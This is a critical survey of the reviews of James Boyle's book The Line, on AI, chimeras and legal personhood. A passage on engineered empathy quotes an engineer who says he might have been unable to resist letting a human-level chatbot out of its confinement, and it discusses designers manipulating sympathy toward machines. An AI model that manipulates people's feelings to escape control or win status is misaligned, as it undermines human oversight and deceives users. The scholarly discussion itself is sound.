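# Reception and criticism of James Boyle's The Line

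## What The Line argues and who has reviewed it

*The Line: AI and the Future of Personhood* is a book by James Boyle, a Scottish-born law professor at Duke University. MIT Press published it on October 22, 2024. Boyle uses "the line" to mean the boundary between persons, who have moral and legal rights, and things, which people can own, sell or destroy. He asks what will happen to that boundary once engineers build machines, or geneticists create animals, with some plausible claim to be persons.

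Before *The Line*, Boyle had written mostly about copyright and the public domain. Duke Law, in *James Boyle's new book The Line*, describes him as a founding board member of Creative Commons, whose licences let authors give work away on stated terms. *The Line* carries one of those licences, so anyone may read, copy or adapt it for free as long as the use is non-commercial, credits Boyle and passes on the same terms. The Duke library's blog, introducing an excerpt from *The Line* (2024), says a Duke Open Monograph Award made the free edition possible.

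The project goes back to "Endowed by Their Creator?", a 2011 article that Boyle's colleagues treated as science fiction. Boyle was then asking whether artificial entities would ever count as moral and legal persons. He told Duke Law that about five years into the project, he realised that people were just as likely to learn something about themselves by trying to answer that question.

### The argument

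Boyle's main claims are that law and morality will face new challenges over personhood this century, that people have not thought adequately about those challenges, and that the debate will not go as they expect.

Boyle begins his argument that the challenges are coming with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who told the *Washington Post* in June 2022 that he believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had experiences. Boyle thinks Lemoine was entirely wrong, but he is interested that a dispute over machine consciousness had moved out of philosophy seminars and into the news. He expects later machines to claim consciousness more credibly.

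Boyle argues that people are unprepared because they worry about what AI will do to employment, or whether it will destroy them, but spend surprisingly little time on whether it might deserve anything. Given how often people have refused to recognise others as persons, he does not trust them to improvise a good answer. His observation about neglect fits public debate better than scholarship. David Gunkel, a scholar at Northern Illinois University who endorsed the book, has written *The Machine Question*, *Robot Rights* and *Person, Thing, Robot* on the subject.

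Boyle bases his prediction that the debate will surprise people mostly on precedent. People long took fluent language as a mark of the human mind, until ChatGPT made that test look foolish to millions of users within months. In a review also titled *The Line*, Hannah Drayson (2025) picks out another of his examples, opposition to vaccines, which has moved from one side of American politics to the other. Boyle therefore declines to tie AI personhood to either party. His concluding chapter gives liberals and conservatives each a case for AI personhood and a case against it, according to the table of contents in *THE LINE* (2026), Shobunsha's announcement of a Japanese translation.

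The five chapters between the introduction and the conclusion cover, in order, empathy (largely through novels and films), artificial intelligence, corporations, nonhuman animals, and creatures that mix the genes or cells of several species. Boyle gives his own position only at the end. He takes a hybrid view, on which every human being is a person regardless of abilities, and so is any nonhuman with the relevant mental capacities.

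Boyle uses two imagined characters throughout. Hal is a computer system that claims to be conscious. The Chimpy is a patented animal with human and chimpanzee DNA, and Boyle prints its name with a registered-trademark sign. In *The line of demarcation of personhood*, Ulyana Belyaeva (2026) explains well why he needs both. Hal challenges the habit of tying personhood to a living body. The Chimpy has a living body closely related to ours, but that kinship doesn't settle what anyone owes it. A test of personhood that works well for one character tends to have trouble with the other.

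Boyle sees two routes by which such a being might cross the line. One is empathy, where people come to recognise that it has moral status, meaning that they owe it consideration for its own sake. The other is efficiency, where the law makes it a legal person, able to hold rights and duties, because that is convenient. Corporations became legal persons this way because commerce runs more smoothly if they can own property, sign contracts and appear in court, though nobody supposes that they feel pain. Belyaeva writes that an AI system might likewise gain legal status because that status helps to allocate responsibility, property and risk, whether or not the system thinks or feels.

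Hal could gain personhood through either empathy or convenience. A legislature might let Hal hold a bank account and be sued without forming any opinion about Hal's inner life. The Chimpy could probably gain personhood only through empathy, since its owner would lose valuable property and it is hard to see who would find its freedom convenient.

### Six reviews

*The Line* seems to have received only six reviews of some substance, half of them in academic journals. Mark DeLong wrote the earliest for 3 Quarks Daily, a website of essays on science, politics and the arts. Drayson reviewed the book in *Leonardo*, a journal about art, science and technology. *The Persona of AI* (2025) appeared in Splice Today, an online magazine of culture and politics. James Gleick's *The Parrot in the Machine* (2025), in the *New York Review of Books*, covered the book together with *The AI Con*, an attack on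 the AI industry's marketing by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. Jae-Seong Lee's *The Rise of Synthetic Entities and the Reconstruction of the Concept of Personhood* (2026) is the most critical of the six. The latest review, by Belyaeva, is in Russian.

| Reviewer | Venue | Date | Kind of piece | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark DeLong | 3 Quarks Daily | 2024 | Web essay | "Thoughtful and compelling" |
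| Drayson | *Leonardo* | January 2025 | Journal review | A generous synthesis, instructive on how badly people predict technology |
| Splice Today | Splice Today | April 2025 | Magazine review | Valuable and readable, but too brief on slavery, colonialism and other countries' law |
| Gleick | *New York Review of Books* | July 2025 | Essay on two books | "Cogent and well-argued", though machines that impersonate people are the nearer danger |
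| Lee | *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* | January 2026 | Journal review | Rich analysis, too relaxed about companies hiding behind AI persons |
| Belyaeva | *Manuscript* | May 2026 | Journal review | Among the most substantial philosophical treatments of AI, with too much faith in science fiction |

No reviewer disliked the book, but this isn't a tested consensus, because most of the pieces are short and several were produced quickly. The three journal reviews total about ten printed pages. Drayson's journal accepted her review on November 27, 2024, five weeks after the book was published, according to the repository record. Lee submitted a review on January 26, 2026, and it was online four days later. These speeds are ordinary for book reviews, which journals seldom scrutinize as closely as research articles. So when a criticism depends on what Boyle argues, the book is a better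 authority than a reviewer's paraphrase.

Lee and Belyaeva both go through the book chapter by chapter, with page references. Lee, who works at a South Korean institute for electronics and telecommunications research, raises an objection to each chapter. Belyaeva, a philosopher at a teacher-training university in Lipetsk, spends most of her review explaining the book and makes two criticisms at the end. Their reviews differ in tone partly because they want different things from the book. Lee wants rules that keep someone answerable when a machine does harm, and judges Boyle by whether he supplies them. Belyaeva wants an account of how a culture decides who counts as a subject, which is much closer to what Boyle set out to write.

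Gleick's essay appeared in the most prominent venue and gives Boyle the least space. Roughly the first two thirds cover the history of chatbots and Bender and Hanna's case against the hype. Before he reaches *The Line*, Gleick concludes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, neither think nor understand. Boyle agrees that present chatbots are not conscious, but he and Gleick differ over which problem deserves attention now. Pairing the book with *The AI Con* was likely to emphasize that difference.

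Duke University's page for *Mark DeLong* lists an adjunct instructor of that name in its Initiative for Science & Society, which makes the first reviewer, broadly, a colleague of Boyle's. An adjunct post in a different part of a large university is a weak tie and no reason to think the praise insincere. Still, DeLong's "thoughtful and compelling" is one of only three press quotations that the bookseller Schweitzer Online prints for the book, and it probably deserves less weight as an independent verdict.

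A more serious gap is that no law review appears to have reviewed *The Line* in the two years since it came out. *Choice*, *Kirkus*, *Publishers Weekly* and *Library Journal*, which guide librarians and booksellers, do not seem to have covered it either, and no newspaper review has surfaced. Law reviews publish few book reviews, so the lack of one is not evidence that the book is poor. But it matters because Boyle is a law professor and a good part of his case is legal history and doctrine: how American courts came to give corporations constitutional rights, and how lawyers have argued for the release of captive chimpanzees. None of the named reviewers appears to hold a post in law, and the three who wrote for journals all work outside the United States, whose law the book is mainly about. When they call the legal chapters instructive or alarming, they are reporting what they learned from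 Boyle, and they are not well placed to judge whether his history is right.

More reviews may follow the Japanese edition, which Shobunsha scheduled for September 14, 2026, with a commentary by its translators, Hiroo Yamagata and Masashi Morimoto. No Japanese review has been found so far.

### Endorsements and passing praise

Legal scholars have praised the book, but as endorsers. Boyle's website for *The Line* carries endorsements from Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School; Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington; Gunkel; and Kate Darling, an MIT researcher who writes about how people treat robots. All four know the field, so their endorsements are decent evidence that specialists take the book seriously. The endorsements contain no criticism, but the format leaves little room for it, since publishers solicit such statements before publication and print the ones that help.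 Lessig is also an old ally of Boyle's, a founder of Creative Commons who served with him on its first board.

The website groups these tributes under a single heading of praise with extracts from reviews and a passage from the *New Yorker*. In that passage, which is neither a review nor an endorsement, Gideon Lewis-Kraus calls the book "terrific" while borrowing a point from Boyle about *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Philip K. Dick's 1968 novel. Bounty hunters in the novel identify androids by testing whether they feel empathy for animals, and kill those that fail. Lewis-Kraus asks who in the novel really lacks empathy.

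The passage almost certainly comes from Lewis-Kraus's 2025 essay on Martha Wells, whose Murderbot novels follow a security robot that has hacked its own controls. *Murderbot hits the big time!*, a blog post of June 14, 2025, identifies him as the writer of a piece on Wells in the magazine's latest issue. Briefly's *Do Androids Dream of Anything at All?* summarizes a *New Yorker* article of the same title that discusses Wells and the history of robots in fiction. The title's play on Philip K. Dick closely fits the quoted passage. If the match is right, the "terrific" that now opens the description on Penguin Random House's page for *The Line* is one friendly adjective from an article about another writer's books.

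Gleick's review was trimmed in a similar way. The extract on Boyle's site runs from "cogent and well-argued" to the remark that people rely on empathy to decide who deserves moral consideration. Gleick's next sentence begins "For now, however", and he goes on to say that the greatest danger at present is a different one. Book publicity commonly shortens quotations like this, and the praise is real, but anyone who read only the extract would not know that Gleick had a reservation.

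### What the reviewers agree on

Reviewers mainly praise the book's clarity and range. Splice Today is the most specific about the writing, reporting that Boyle avoids the excesses of academic prose and that his logic is never hard to follow, even through court cases and philosophy. Drayson calls his explanations generous and admires how well he synthesises the long debate over which mental abilities should count. Belyaeva credits him with connecting philosophy and law without reducing either to the other, and even Lee, after pages of objections, expects the pairing of empathy and efficiency to guide later writers. Boyle was aiming for both clarity and range. On his website, he hoped the book would be readable and perhaps occasionally funny, and he promised to take films, novels and disputes over corporate rights as seriously as abstract philosophy. The reviewers who discuss his use of fiction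 disagree about how much he should have included. Belyaeva thinks he relies on it too heavily, while Splice Today wanted more.

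## The dispute over fiction and empathy

Whether Boyle uses too much or too little fiction depends on why he uses it. In his introduction, which he posted online on September 1, 2024 as *Read An Excerpt From The Line*, he writes that he wants to understand how people will discuss personhood as well as how they should. He expects their arguments to draw on ideas they already have, from sources that include books, films, political fights, histories of emancipation and views on animal rights. In *About the Book*, a note he wrote in 2024 before publication, he calls these sources the "cultural materials" from which people will build new conceptions of personhood.

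### What the stories do

Boyle says the books and films he draws on range from *Erewhon* to *Blade Runner*. *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, describes a country that destroyed most of its machines for fear that they would evolve minds. Boyle's chapter on AI, which the *Montréal Review* excerpted in July 2025 as *Artificial Intelligence*, opens with a passage of Butler's warning. Butler writes that there is no comfort in machines having little consciousness now, since a mollusc doesn't have much either.

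The chapter on empathy discusses Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* and Ridley Scott's 1982 film adaptation, *Blade Runner*, alongside Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith argued that nobody can feel another person's pain directly, so people imagine themselves in the other's place. According to Lee, Boyle draws on Smith to argue that the circle of persons has widened less through dispassionate argument than through people learning to imagine others' pain.

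Stories help because they give readers someone to imagine. For instance, it is hard to judge an argument about what anyone owes the Chimpy before picturing what its life would be like.

People in Dick's novel also use empathy to exclude others. Jones (2018) writes in *Lessons on robots from the book that inspired Blade Runner* that the novel's premise is that empathy defines humanness, and only an empathy test called the Voight-Kampff can expose an android. Boyle discussed the test on December 14, 2024, on Macro N Cheese, a podcast from a progressive non-profit. The examiner asks about tortoises, butterflies and a calfskin wallet. Boyle concludes that humans are the ones failing the test, because they feel no concern for the androids they kill for giving the wrong answers.

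Lewis-Kraus takes up this irony in the *New Yorker*. He asks whether people are empathetic enough to include AIs in their moral world and whether AIs are empathetic enough to deserve it. He repeats Boyle's reading approvingly but does not assess it. The reading fits the film better than the novel. One of Dick's androids cuts the legs off a spider to see whether it can still walk, so the empathy test does detect a real difference. That difference may not justify killing androids, however, and the irony still applies to that question.

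Boyle is also interested in how quickly *Blade Runner* can change a viewer's mind. The film shows a replicant, its word for an android, as a beautiful woman, then as a frightened child, a killing machine or a ballerina, sometimes for only a second. Boyle told Macro N Cheese that each image primes a different reaction and changes the viewer's moral assessment, although the replicant stays the same. He calls this the "moral stroboscope" because he thinks the film induces a kind of moral seizure, in which viewers notice how easily someone can manipulate their intuitions. They then have to work out the right response, and he thinks fiction has been one of the most productive ways to explore how. Belyaeva finds the same shifts in his treatment of animals, slaves, dolls and automata, any of which people may see as a person, a thing, a threat, a toy or a creature in pain.

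An argument can have the same effect as an image. Boyle asks readers whether they would give the same answer about the Chimpy if they had just discussed fetal personhood. A reader who has just defended the fetus because it is human may feel bound to give more weight to the Chimpy's human DNA, and one who has just rejected that defence may give it less, though the animal is the same in both cases. On the podcast, Boyle described how progressives thinking about AI could be swayed in the same way. They may well lead the campaign for robot rights if they first hear that it is the next stage of the civil rights movement, but they may see the same proposal as a cynical trick if they first hear how corporations came to claim constitutional rights.

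### Fiction as evidence

DeLong says in his 3 Quarks Daily essay that the fiction enriches the book's argument and widens its audience. That seems right, since few people outside universities would pick up a book about legal personality, but fiction can also mislead the readers it attracts.

Belyaeva accepts that science fiction helps bring moral intuitions to light, but thinks *The Line* sometimes relies on it too heavily. She argues that fiction does not always let us separate the experience of meeting another mind from the effects of artistic convention, which limits its value as evidence. In *Blade Runner*, for example, human actors play the replicants, and the lighting and music help prompt the audience to pity them.

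Boyle does not cite *Blade Runner* as evidence that machines can have feelings. If he did, this objection would defeat his argument, because a scriptwriter can simply decide that they do. As Lee's summary of the AI chapter shows, he discusses machine consciousness mainly through two philosophical thought experiments, Alan Turing's imitation game and John Searle's Chinese Room. The passage from *Erewhon* comes closest to using a novel as evidence about machines, but it is an argument from evolution whose strength would be the same in an essay.

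Boyle mostly uses fiction as evidence about people, and the objection is much weaker against that use. If people have learned from films what a robot pleading for its life looks like, the conventions of those films are part of what he is studying. Belyaeva's own review suggests this answer. Citing pages 8 and 9, she reports that he wants to know how cultures actually conduct disputes over personhood, and that they rely partly on artistic images. Drayson does not discuss the fiction, but she understands his aim similarly. She says he doubts that moral philosophy can work out what is coming, and looks instead at how the experience of using a technology changes people's judgments.

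Boyle also has some evidence from real encounters. In the introduction he quotes Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* technology columnist whose long conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot left him "deeply unsettled, even frightened". He also quotes a software engineer with ten years' experience who had thought Lemoine was bonkers, but then fell in love with a chatbot himself and described the feeling as having his brain hacked. Boyle presumably chose these cases because they are striking, and they don't show how common such reactions are. But they involve no actors or soundtrack, and they support the same conclusion as the stroboscope, that a person can know what a system is and still feel differently about it from one moment to the next.

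Belyaeva's objection has more force when Boyle draws a moral from a story. In *Blade Runner*, humans clearly fail the test of empathy, because the audience sees replicants grieve and fear death. Whether a real machine feels anything is the point in dispute. The film can persuade viewers that killing a being like Roy Batty, the replicant leader, would be wrong, but it can't help them tell whether a real machine is such a being.

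Even so, some fiction works as moral argument. On the podcast, Boyle discussed two *Star Trek* characters: Spock, who is half human and half alien, and Data, an android. Most people would find it repulsive to eat Spock or send him to the salt mines, so human DNA cannot be all that matters to them morally. Data has no biology at all. Boyle argues that the writers change one variable at a time, much as a philosopher does with an invented case. The writers stipulate that the character has a mind and explore what follows, so it matters less that the mind is fictional. Years of affection for the characters may still influence viewers' judgments.

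Boyle had heard a version of this complaint before the book came out. He told Macro N Cheese that colleagues had asked why a serious academic was writing about science fiction instead of just doing the moral philosophy, and that he addresses the question in the book. He said this in 2024, before the reviews by Splice Today, Lee and Belyaeva appeared.

The Splice Today reviewer makes the opposite complaint, that Boyle could usefully have drawn on more science fiction, especially recent work. The reviewer thinks of the genre as a series of thought experiments worked through dramatically, and notes that once the opening chapter is over, Boyle takes his examples of debate about personhood mainly from court rulings and philosophers' papers. The other reviews support this, since the pages that Lee and Belyaeva cite for the empathy chapter all fall between 33 and 54, in a book of more than 300 pages.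 Hal and the Chimpy recur throughout, but they are Boyle's own inventions and he uses them as test cases.

The request for recent fiction is a stronger criticism than the reviewer makes it seem. If stories matter because people will think with them, Boyle needs stories that people know now, but the two works at the centre of his chapter date from 1968 and 1982. In 2024 he told GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, that they were "the source of the Nile" for his views, which explains why he chose them but doesn't show that they still shape anyone else's. The host of Macro N Cheese offered a newer example, *The Wild Robot*, an animated film in which a robot comes to care for wild animals and resists being taken back. The film had made his child cry. Boyle had not seen it, which came out only weeks before his book, but said it sounded like exactly his themes.

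### Engineered empathy

Lee objects to relying on empathy at all, whether a film or a machine arouses it. Designers could choose a robot's face and voice to arouse compassion. Lee argues that any status the robot gained this way would rest on deception, because the designers would have exploited an emotional weakness to win it legal rights. Lee calls this "moral hijacking" and contrasts it with the empathy that helped to extend human rights. Lee proposes institutional defences against manipulation, and suggests that whenever people empathise with a machine, they also ask whether anything about it justifies the feeling.

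This criticism of Boyle is partly unfair. Lee cites pages 51 and 54 of *The Line* for the claim that technical priming can engineer empathy, so the objection starts from a point Boyle had already made. Boyle's introduction is just as wary. He recalls the seal of the British abolitionists, which showed a kneeling slave in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?", and asks what happens if a similar burst of sympathy leads people to see a clever chatbot as a person. He even imagines people enfranchising AIs out of empathy and then being destroyed by them. In his account, empathy and moral reasoning have to correct each other.

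Lee and Boyle disagree over how much misplaced sympathy matters. Talking to a Roomba or pitying a mine-clearing robot that has lost a leg may be irrational, but Lee reports that Boyle suggests, on pages 33 to 35, that such feelings could restrain the use of technology better than cold efficiency would. Lee sees them mainly as a weakness for companies to exploit. They could both be right, since pity for a mine-clearing robot does little harm but legal rights granted out of pity could do a lot.

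The abolitionists' seal also complicates Lee's contrast between past and present. Its designers set out to arouse sympathy as deliberately as any robot maker. Their appeal was sound because the people it depicted really were suffering, though nobody could have known that from the picture alone. A feeling can therefore be engineered without being misplaced. Lee is right to ask the further question, which people can't answer through empathy.

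Lee is less convincing about what companies stand to gain. A company would normally lose valuable property if a machine it owned became a legal person, though it might accept that loss if it wanted the machine to take the blame for some harm. Customers who are fond of a chatbot keep using it, so companies can profit from affection without any change in the law. They therefore have good reason to engineer empathy, but demands for legal rights may be an unwanted side effect.

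Lee does not consider that companies might also engineer indifference to machines. Boyle told GeekWire he would bet that within this century some companies will advertise that they treat their AIs as people, much as shops advertise fair-trade coffee. He expected others to sell "loyal cybernetic servants" that need no more consideration than a vacuum cleaner. If one of these servants did have experiences, its maker could keep customers comfortable by giving it a flat voice and no face. A rule that only stopped companies from making machines too lovable would not protect it.

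Lee's strongest point is the call for institutional defences. Boyle's introduction and his two interviews describe the danger but propose no rule against it. On the podcast, he spoke of the need to pull back from a manipulated reaction and work out the right response, which leaves the job to each person. The engineer in Boyle's introduction could not do this, although he had followed AI safety research for years and wrote that he should have known better. He thought that if the chatbot had been a human-level AI, he might have been helpless to resist letting it out of its confinement.

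## Consciousness and the test for personhood

People can't tell through empathy whether a machine feels anything, and in his chapter on AI, Boyle asks whether any test could show it. He is sure that present systems are not conscious, and says so about chatbots on his website. He is undecided about whether machines could ever be conscious, but his argument depends only on his forecast that, long before this century ends, well-informed people will reasonably disagree about whether some AI is conscious.

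### Sentences and sentience

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the interrogator fails, Turing argued, people have little ground for denying that the machine thinks, since they have no direct access to one another's minds either. Boyle can see why a lawyer would like this test, since it ignores what the candidate looks like, seems to offer a definite answer, and resembles the surveys used in trademark cases to find out whether people confuse two brands. But babies and people in comas would fail it, and they are undoubtedly persons, so at most it could be a way for nonhumans to qualify as persons.

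The best-known objection comes from the philosopher John Searle. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with rules for which Chinese characters to hand out in response to those he is given. People outside might think they were talking to a Chinese speaker, though the man understands none of it. Boyle thinks this describes ChatGPT very well. A large language model uses patterns in a vast body of text to predict the next word, and he says that anyone trying to build a Chinese Room could hardly do better. He sums up the lesson as "Sentences do not imply sentience".

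Boyle believes that ChatGPT has damaged the Turing test more than Searle did, because most of its users know that their fluent partner is only a chatbot. Drayson agrees that language no longer seems even a faintly viable place to draw the line. Gleick ends his essay by declaring the test "done" because it has proved only that machines can fool people. He is a little fairer to Turing than Boyle is, pointing out that Turing never claimed to have solved the mystery of consciousness. Boyle quotes Turing saying much the same, but elsewhere writes as if Turing took a convincing conversation as proof of a conscious mind.

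Searle also made a broader claim, that no machine could be conscious merely by running a program, because consciousness is a biological process like digestion. He asked readers to imagine a program running on billions of old beer cans, which windmills knock together until one pops up bearing the words "I am thirsty". Nobody would believe that the cans were thirsty. Boyle replies that the example shows at most that beer cans are the wrong hardware. Searle assumes that only living tissue could be the right hardware, but something else might be. A brain is conscious even though no single neuron is, and Boyle compares Searle to the Victorians who found it absurd that a mind could evolve from simple cells.

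Some current theories of consciousness leave more room for conscious machines than Searle did. Computational functionalism, for example, holds that the right kind of information processing is enough, whether it happens in a brain or a computer. Boyle cites a survey of such theories that found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing AI systems, but concluded that if functionalism is true, engineers could realistically build a conscious one in the near term. He also reports a caution from one of the survey's authors, who said that its conclusions are meaningful only if the theories are correct, and that the theories are not correct.

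Belyaeva praises Boyle for not concluding that machine consciousness is impossible just because chatbots lack it. She is right, and this is the best-argued part of the chapter. His certainty that chatbots aren't conscious is less well supported. It depends on describing them as predictors of the next word, which fits newer models less completely because developers also train them by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. A functionalist would want to know what processing happens inside such a model, however it learned. None of this is evidence that chatbots feel anything, but Boyle's claim that ChatGPT is "certainly" not conscious is a strong one for an author who suggests "Radical Agnostic", a phrase he saw on a bumper sticker, as the motto for predictions about AI.

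### The inscrutability paradox

Boyle also expects people to see a system they understand as a mere machine and to be readier to see a mind in one they don't. He calls this the inscrutability paradox and illustrates it with two dangerous AIs, Literal and Rogue. Literal follows its instructions exactly, with terrible results, like the imaginary factory system that is told to make paperclips and converts the Earth into them. Rogue makes decisions that nobody can predict or explain. Rogue would probably frighten people more, but they would also be more likely to think it conscious.

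Belyaeva considers this one of the most productive ideas in the book. Lee accepts it as a claim about psychology but warns against acting on it, partly because doing so could create a responsibility gap. Lee also insists that people should not attribute free will to an algorithm merely because they can't see how it works. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay adapted from *The Problem of Personhood* (2026), similarly argues that a surprising output may reflect chance, and that people who read a will into it are confusing autonomy with unpredictability.

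Both warnings are sound, but Boyle is mostly predicting how people will react, and they could react that way and still be wrong. His prediction needs a qualification, because people probably attribute a mind to a mysterious system only when it also behaves as if it has one, for instance by talking or by refusing an order. Boyle himself describes a neural network that predicts breast cancer from mammograms, although its designers don't know exactly what it detects in the pixels, and he mentions nobody who takes it for a person.

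### Who belongs inside the line

Even if everyone agreed that Hal was conscious, they would still need a rule for deciding whether Hal was a person. One option is to go by abilities such as reasoning, communicating, making moral choices and planning for the future. Hal and the Chimpy might then qualify, but infants and people in comas might not. Another is to go by species, which protects every human being but excludes any Hal, however intelligent or sensitive.

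Boyle's hybrid view is meant to avoid both exclusions. *The Line We Are Compelled to Confront* (Rainie, 2025) reports that he restated it in a keynote at Elon University in September 2025. He said that humans are inside the line "as of right", while other entities need only plausibly have the qualities that people believe give them moral status. Belyaeva thinks this view is the most mature part of the book because Boyle extends humanism without giving up universal human rights.

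The rule that every human being is a person can't settle when a human life begins or ends, and Boyle reminded the Elon audience that people still fight over both. He also told them that the rule covers humans regardless of "lack of brain activity", which taken literally would include a brain-dead patient, whom American law counts as dead. Belyaeva's version is narrower and covers all living human beings.

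Lee argues that the hybrid view doesn't resolve the conflict between the two tests. If it protects humans of low intelligence but excludes hybrid creatures of superior intelligence, he writes, it returns to discrimination by lineage. But the view doesn't exclude those creatures. Lee himself reports, citing pages 233 and 234, that Boyle would recognise nonhumans with higher mental capacities as persons, and Belyaeva's account and Boyle's keynote agree. Lee's objection is a good one against a pure species test, but Boyle rejects that test.

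Lee could have objected more narrowly that the hybrid view requires nonhumans, but not humans, to qualify for personhood by ability. A Chimpy with the mind of a severely disabled person might therefore be denied personhood while that person has it. Boyle accepts this inequality so that no human being ever has to pass a test. Lee would base personhood on the capacity to suffer or on mutual relationships, and describes being human as something people must constantly acquire through their relations with others. This has a more serious drawback, since anyone who must keep acquiring a status can also lose it. A person in a permanent coma, for example, may be unable to suffer or to take part in a relationship.

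### Rights, duties and a third category

Lee's other objection is that legal personhood traditionally rests on a bargain in which those who hold rights also bear duties. Animals and present AI systems can't understand or perform legal duties, so he thinks making them persons would make the law less predictable and might eventually threaten the most vulnerable humans.

Infants are the obvious difficulty. A newborn can inherit a house and has a right not to be harmed, but has no duties to anyone. Lee could reply that infants grow up to bear duties, but this is not true of a child with a profound and permanent disability. He could say instead that the child belongs to a species whose members normally bear duties, but that would base the child's rights on species rather than reciprocity. Applied strictly, the principle would endanger people Lee wants it to protect.

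Reciprocity makes more sense as a condition for particular rights. It seems reasonable that anything allowed to sign contracts should be answerable for breaking them. Boyle and Lee are closer on this point than Lee's review suggests, because Boyle expects any legal status for AI to include duties as well as rights. The principle might even favour Hal over the Chimpy. A capable AI could perhaps keep a contract, which no chimpanzee can do, though the chimpanzee is much more clearly able to suffer.

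Lee suggests recognising animals as "moral patients", beings that others can wrong, or creating a third legal category of quasi-personhood for them. In the book, Boyle had already predicted that the law would almost certainly develop a similar intermediate status for AI, with more protection than a mere machine gets but less than full personhood.

Agreeing on such a category, between person and thing, settles very little unless its purpose is specified. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked for consideration of an "electronic persons" status for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for making good any damage they caused. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed a letter opposing this, and later EU proposals dropped it. The Parliament's category was meant to assign liability, whereas Lee's would protect creatures that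 feel pain.

### Muddling through

Reviewers disagree about whether Boyle should have offered firmer answers. DeLong notes in his 3 Quarks Daily essay that Boyle never promised a clean answer. Splice Today says the book aims to work out how to think about personhood, with Boyle's own position as one worked example. Drayson values the book for drawing attention to developments that might catch people unprepared rather than trying to predict the future.

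Drayson slightly understates how much Boyle predicts. Boyle expects societies eventually to redraw the line to include machine intelligences, whether or not they would be right to. What he calls the book's one firm prediction is that people will hand more and more decisions to computer systems, conscious or not.

Lee reports that Boyle expects humanity to "muddle through" without a clear theory, and suggests that this may be complacent when AI and biotechnology are developing much faster than corporate personhood did. He wants more than predictions or warnings, and would rather people decided now what principles to establish.

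Boyle's case for waiting draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who argued some thirty years earlier that nobody could say whether AIs should be legal persons until daily life with them made the question urgent, and that by then experience might have changed how people saw it. Boyle's own experience supports this. When he began the project, he expected to test a candidate with more searching questions than Turing's, such as what it thought about the meaning of life. ChatGPT then showed that a system could produce plausible answers from what humans had already written. A legal test based on his original idea might have granted personhood to chatbots that he is sure are not conscious.

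Boyle is also predicting that society will muddle through, and he does defend a principle of his own in the hybrid view. Lee's demand is more persuasive for rules that don't depend on consciousness. For example, legislators could decide today, without a theory of mind, that an AI's autonomy never excuses its makers.

### What would change people's minds

At Elon, someone asked Boyle for his own tests of whether an AI had become conscious, and he named three developments. An AI might learn through a body, so that it understood chairs from lifting them and falling over them. It might produce innovations that transform a field. Or AI systems might form communities and show moral concern for one another.

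Rainie's article presents these three criteria as Boyle's new tests for possible AI consciousness, but they come from the book, as Boyle said in his answer. They are also weaker than tests, since he writes in the AI chapter that they may not be necessary for consciousness and are certainly not sufficient, though they would make people more likely to believe that an AI was conscious. At Elon, he likewise spoke of what might change people's minds.

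Mathematics offers a way to examine the second, because some of its well-known problems have gone unsolved for decades. An AI that solves one of them seems to meet Boyle's standard in the book, which is creativity that goes beyond human knowledge. His 2024 description of ChatGPT as limited to the patterns in existing words would fit such a system poorly.

Boyle's wording at Elon is more demanding. He asked for innovation that goes beyond anything derived from prior human knowledge and makes people realise they had been looking at a whole field wrongly. Hardly any human mathematician could meet the first condition, since proofs build on earlier work. On the second, a proof of a conjecture confirms what people already suspected. A disproof comes closer, because it overturns an expectation and may give mathematicians new objects to study, but humans still posed the question and knew the answer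 could be "false". Neither clearly meets the Elon standard unless its methods go on to reshape the subject.

Boyle's chapter also contains a reason not to rely much on innovation. He quotes an account of how AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, overturned centuries of received wisdom about the game with surprising moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became even stronger without studying any human games. Within Go, that is close to what he asked for at Elon. Yet he says AlphaGo Zero is nothing remotely like general AI, and he never suggests it might be conscious.

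Moral concern among AIs, like conversation, would be hard to verify because a model trained on human writing can imitate it. That writing contains plenty of examples of solidarity, so kind words between chatbots would show little. Helping another system to its own disadvantage, when nobody had trained or told it to, would be better evidence of an AI's concern.

The three indicators also bear on Belyaeva's second criticism of the book, that Boyle compares AI and biotechnology convincingly but doesn't always combine them in a single model. She says he discusses AI in terms of language, consciousness and agency, but biotechnology in terms of the fear of violating species boundaries and historical arguments about human rights. The hybrid view partly answers her, since it sets the same requirement for every nonhuman, but the indicators support her complaint. An ordinary chimpanzee already learns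 through its body and cares for its companions, and few people would ask it to transform a field before accepting that it can suffer. Boyle asks Hal for evidence to make up for the lack of shared biology, whereas with the Chimpy the harder problem is what people owe a creature whose feelings they hardly doubt.

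## Corporate power, present harms and the book's American focus

Corporations became legal persons without passing any test of consciousness, and American courts later gave them constitutional rights. DeLong and Drayson both single out Boyle's chapter on this history for praise, and Drayson calls it "interesting, instructive, and disturbing".

### How companies came to use the Fourteenth Amendment

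The states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868, three years after the Civil War, mainly to protect formerly enslaved people. It forbids states to deny any person equal protection of the laws, or to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process. Because these clauses protect every "person", companies could try to claim that protection too.

In 1882 Roscoe Conkling, a former senator who had sat on the committee that drafted the Fourteenth Amendment, argued before the Supreme Court for the Southern Pacific Railroad. He said the drafters had meant the word "person" to cover corporations, though historians have found little evidence for this claim. Winkler (2018) explains in *We the Corporations* that a procedural problem prevented a final ruling in that case, but the justices soon accepted that the amendment gave corporations rights.

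The turning point was *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), a tax dispute. The court reporter, a former railroad president, wrote in a headnote that Chief Justice Morrison Waite had said the Court did not wish to hear argument about whether equal protection applied to corporations, because "We are all of opinion that it does" (quoted in the American history blog AmericanStudier, 2019). The headnote was not part of the official decision, which dealt with narrower questions, but later courts treated the matter as settled.

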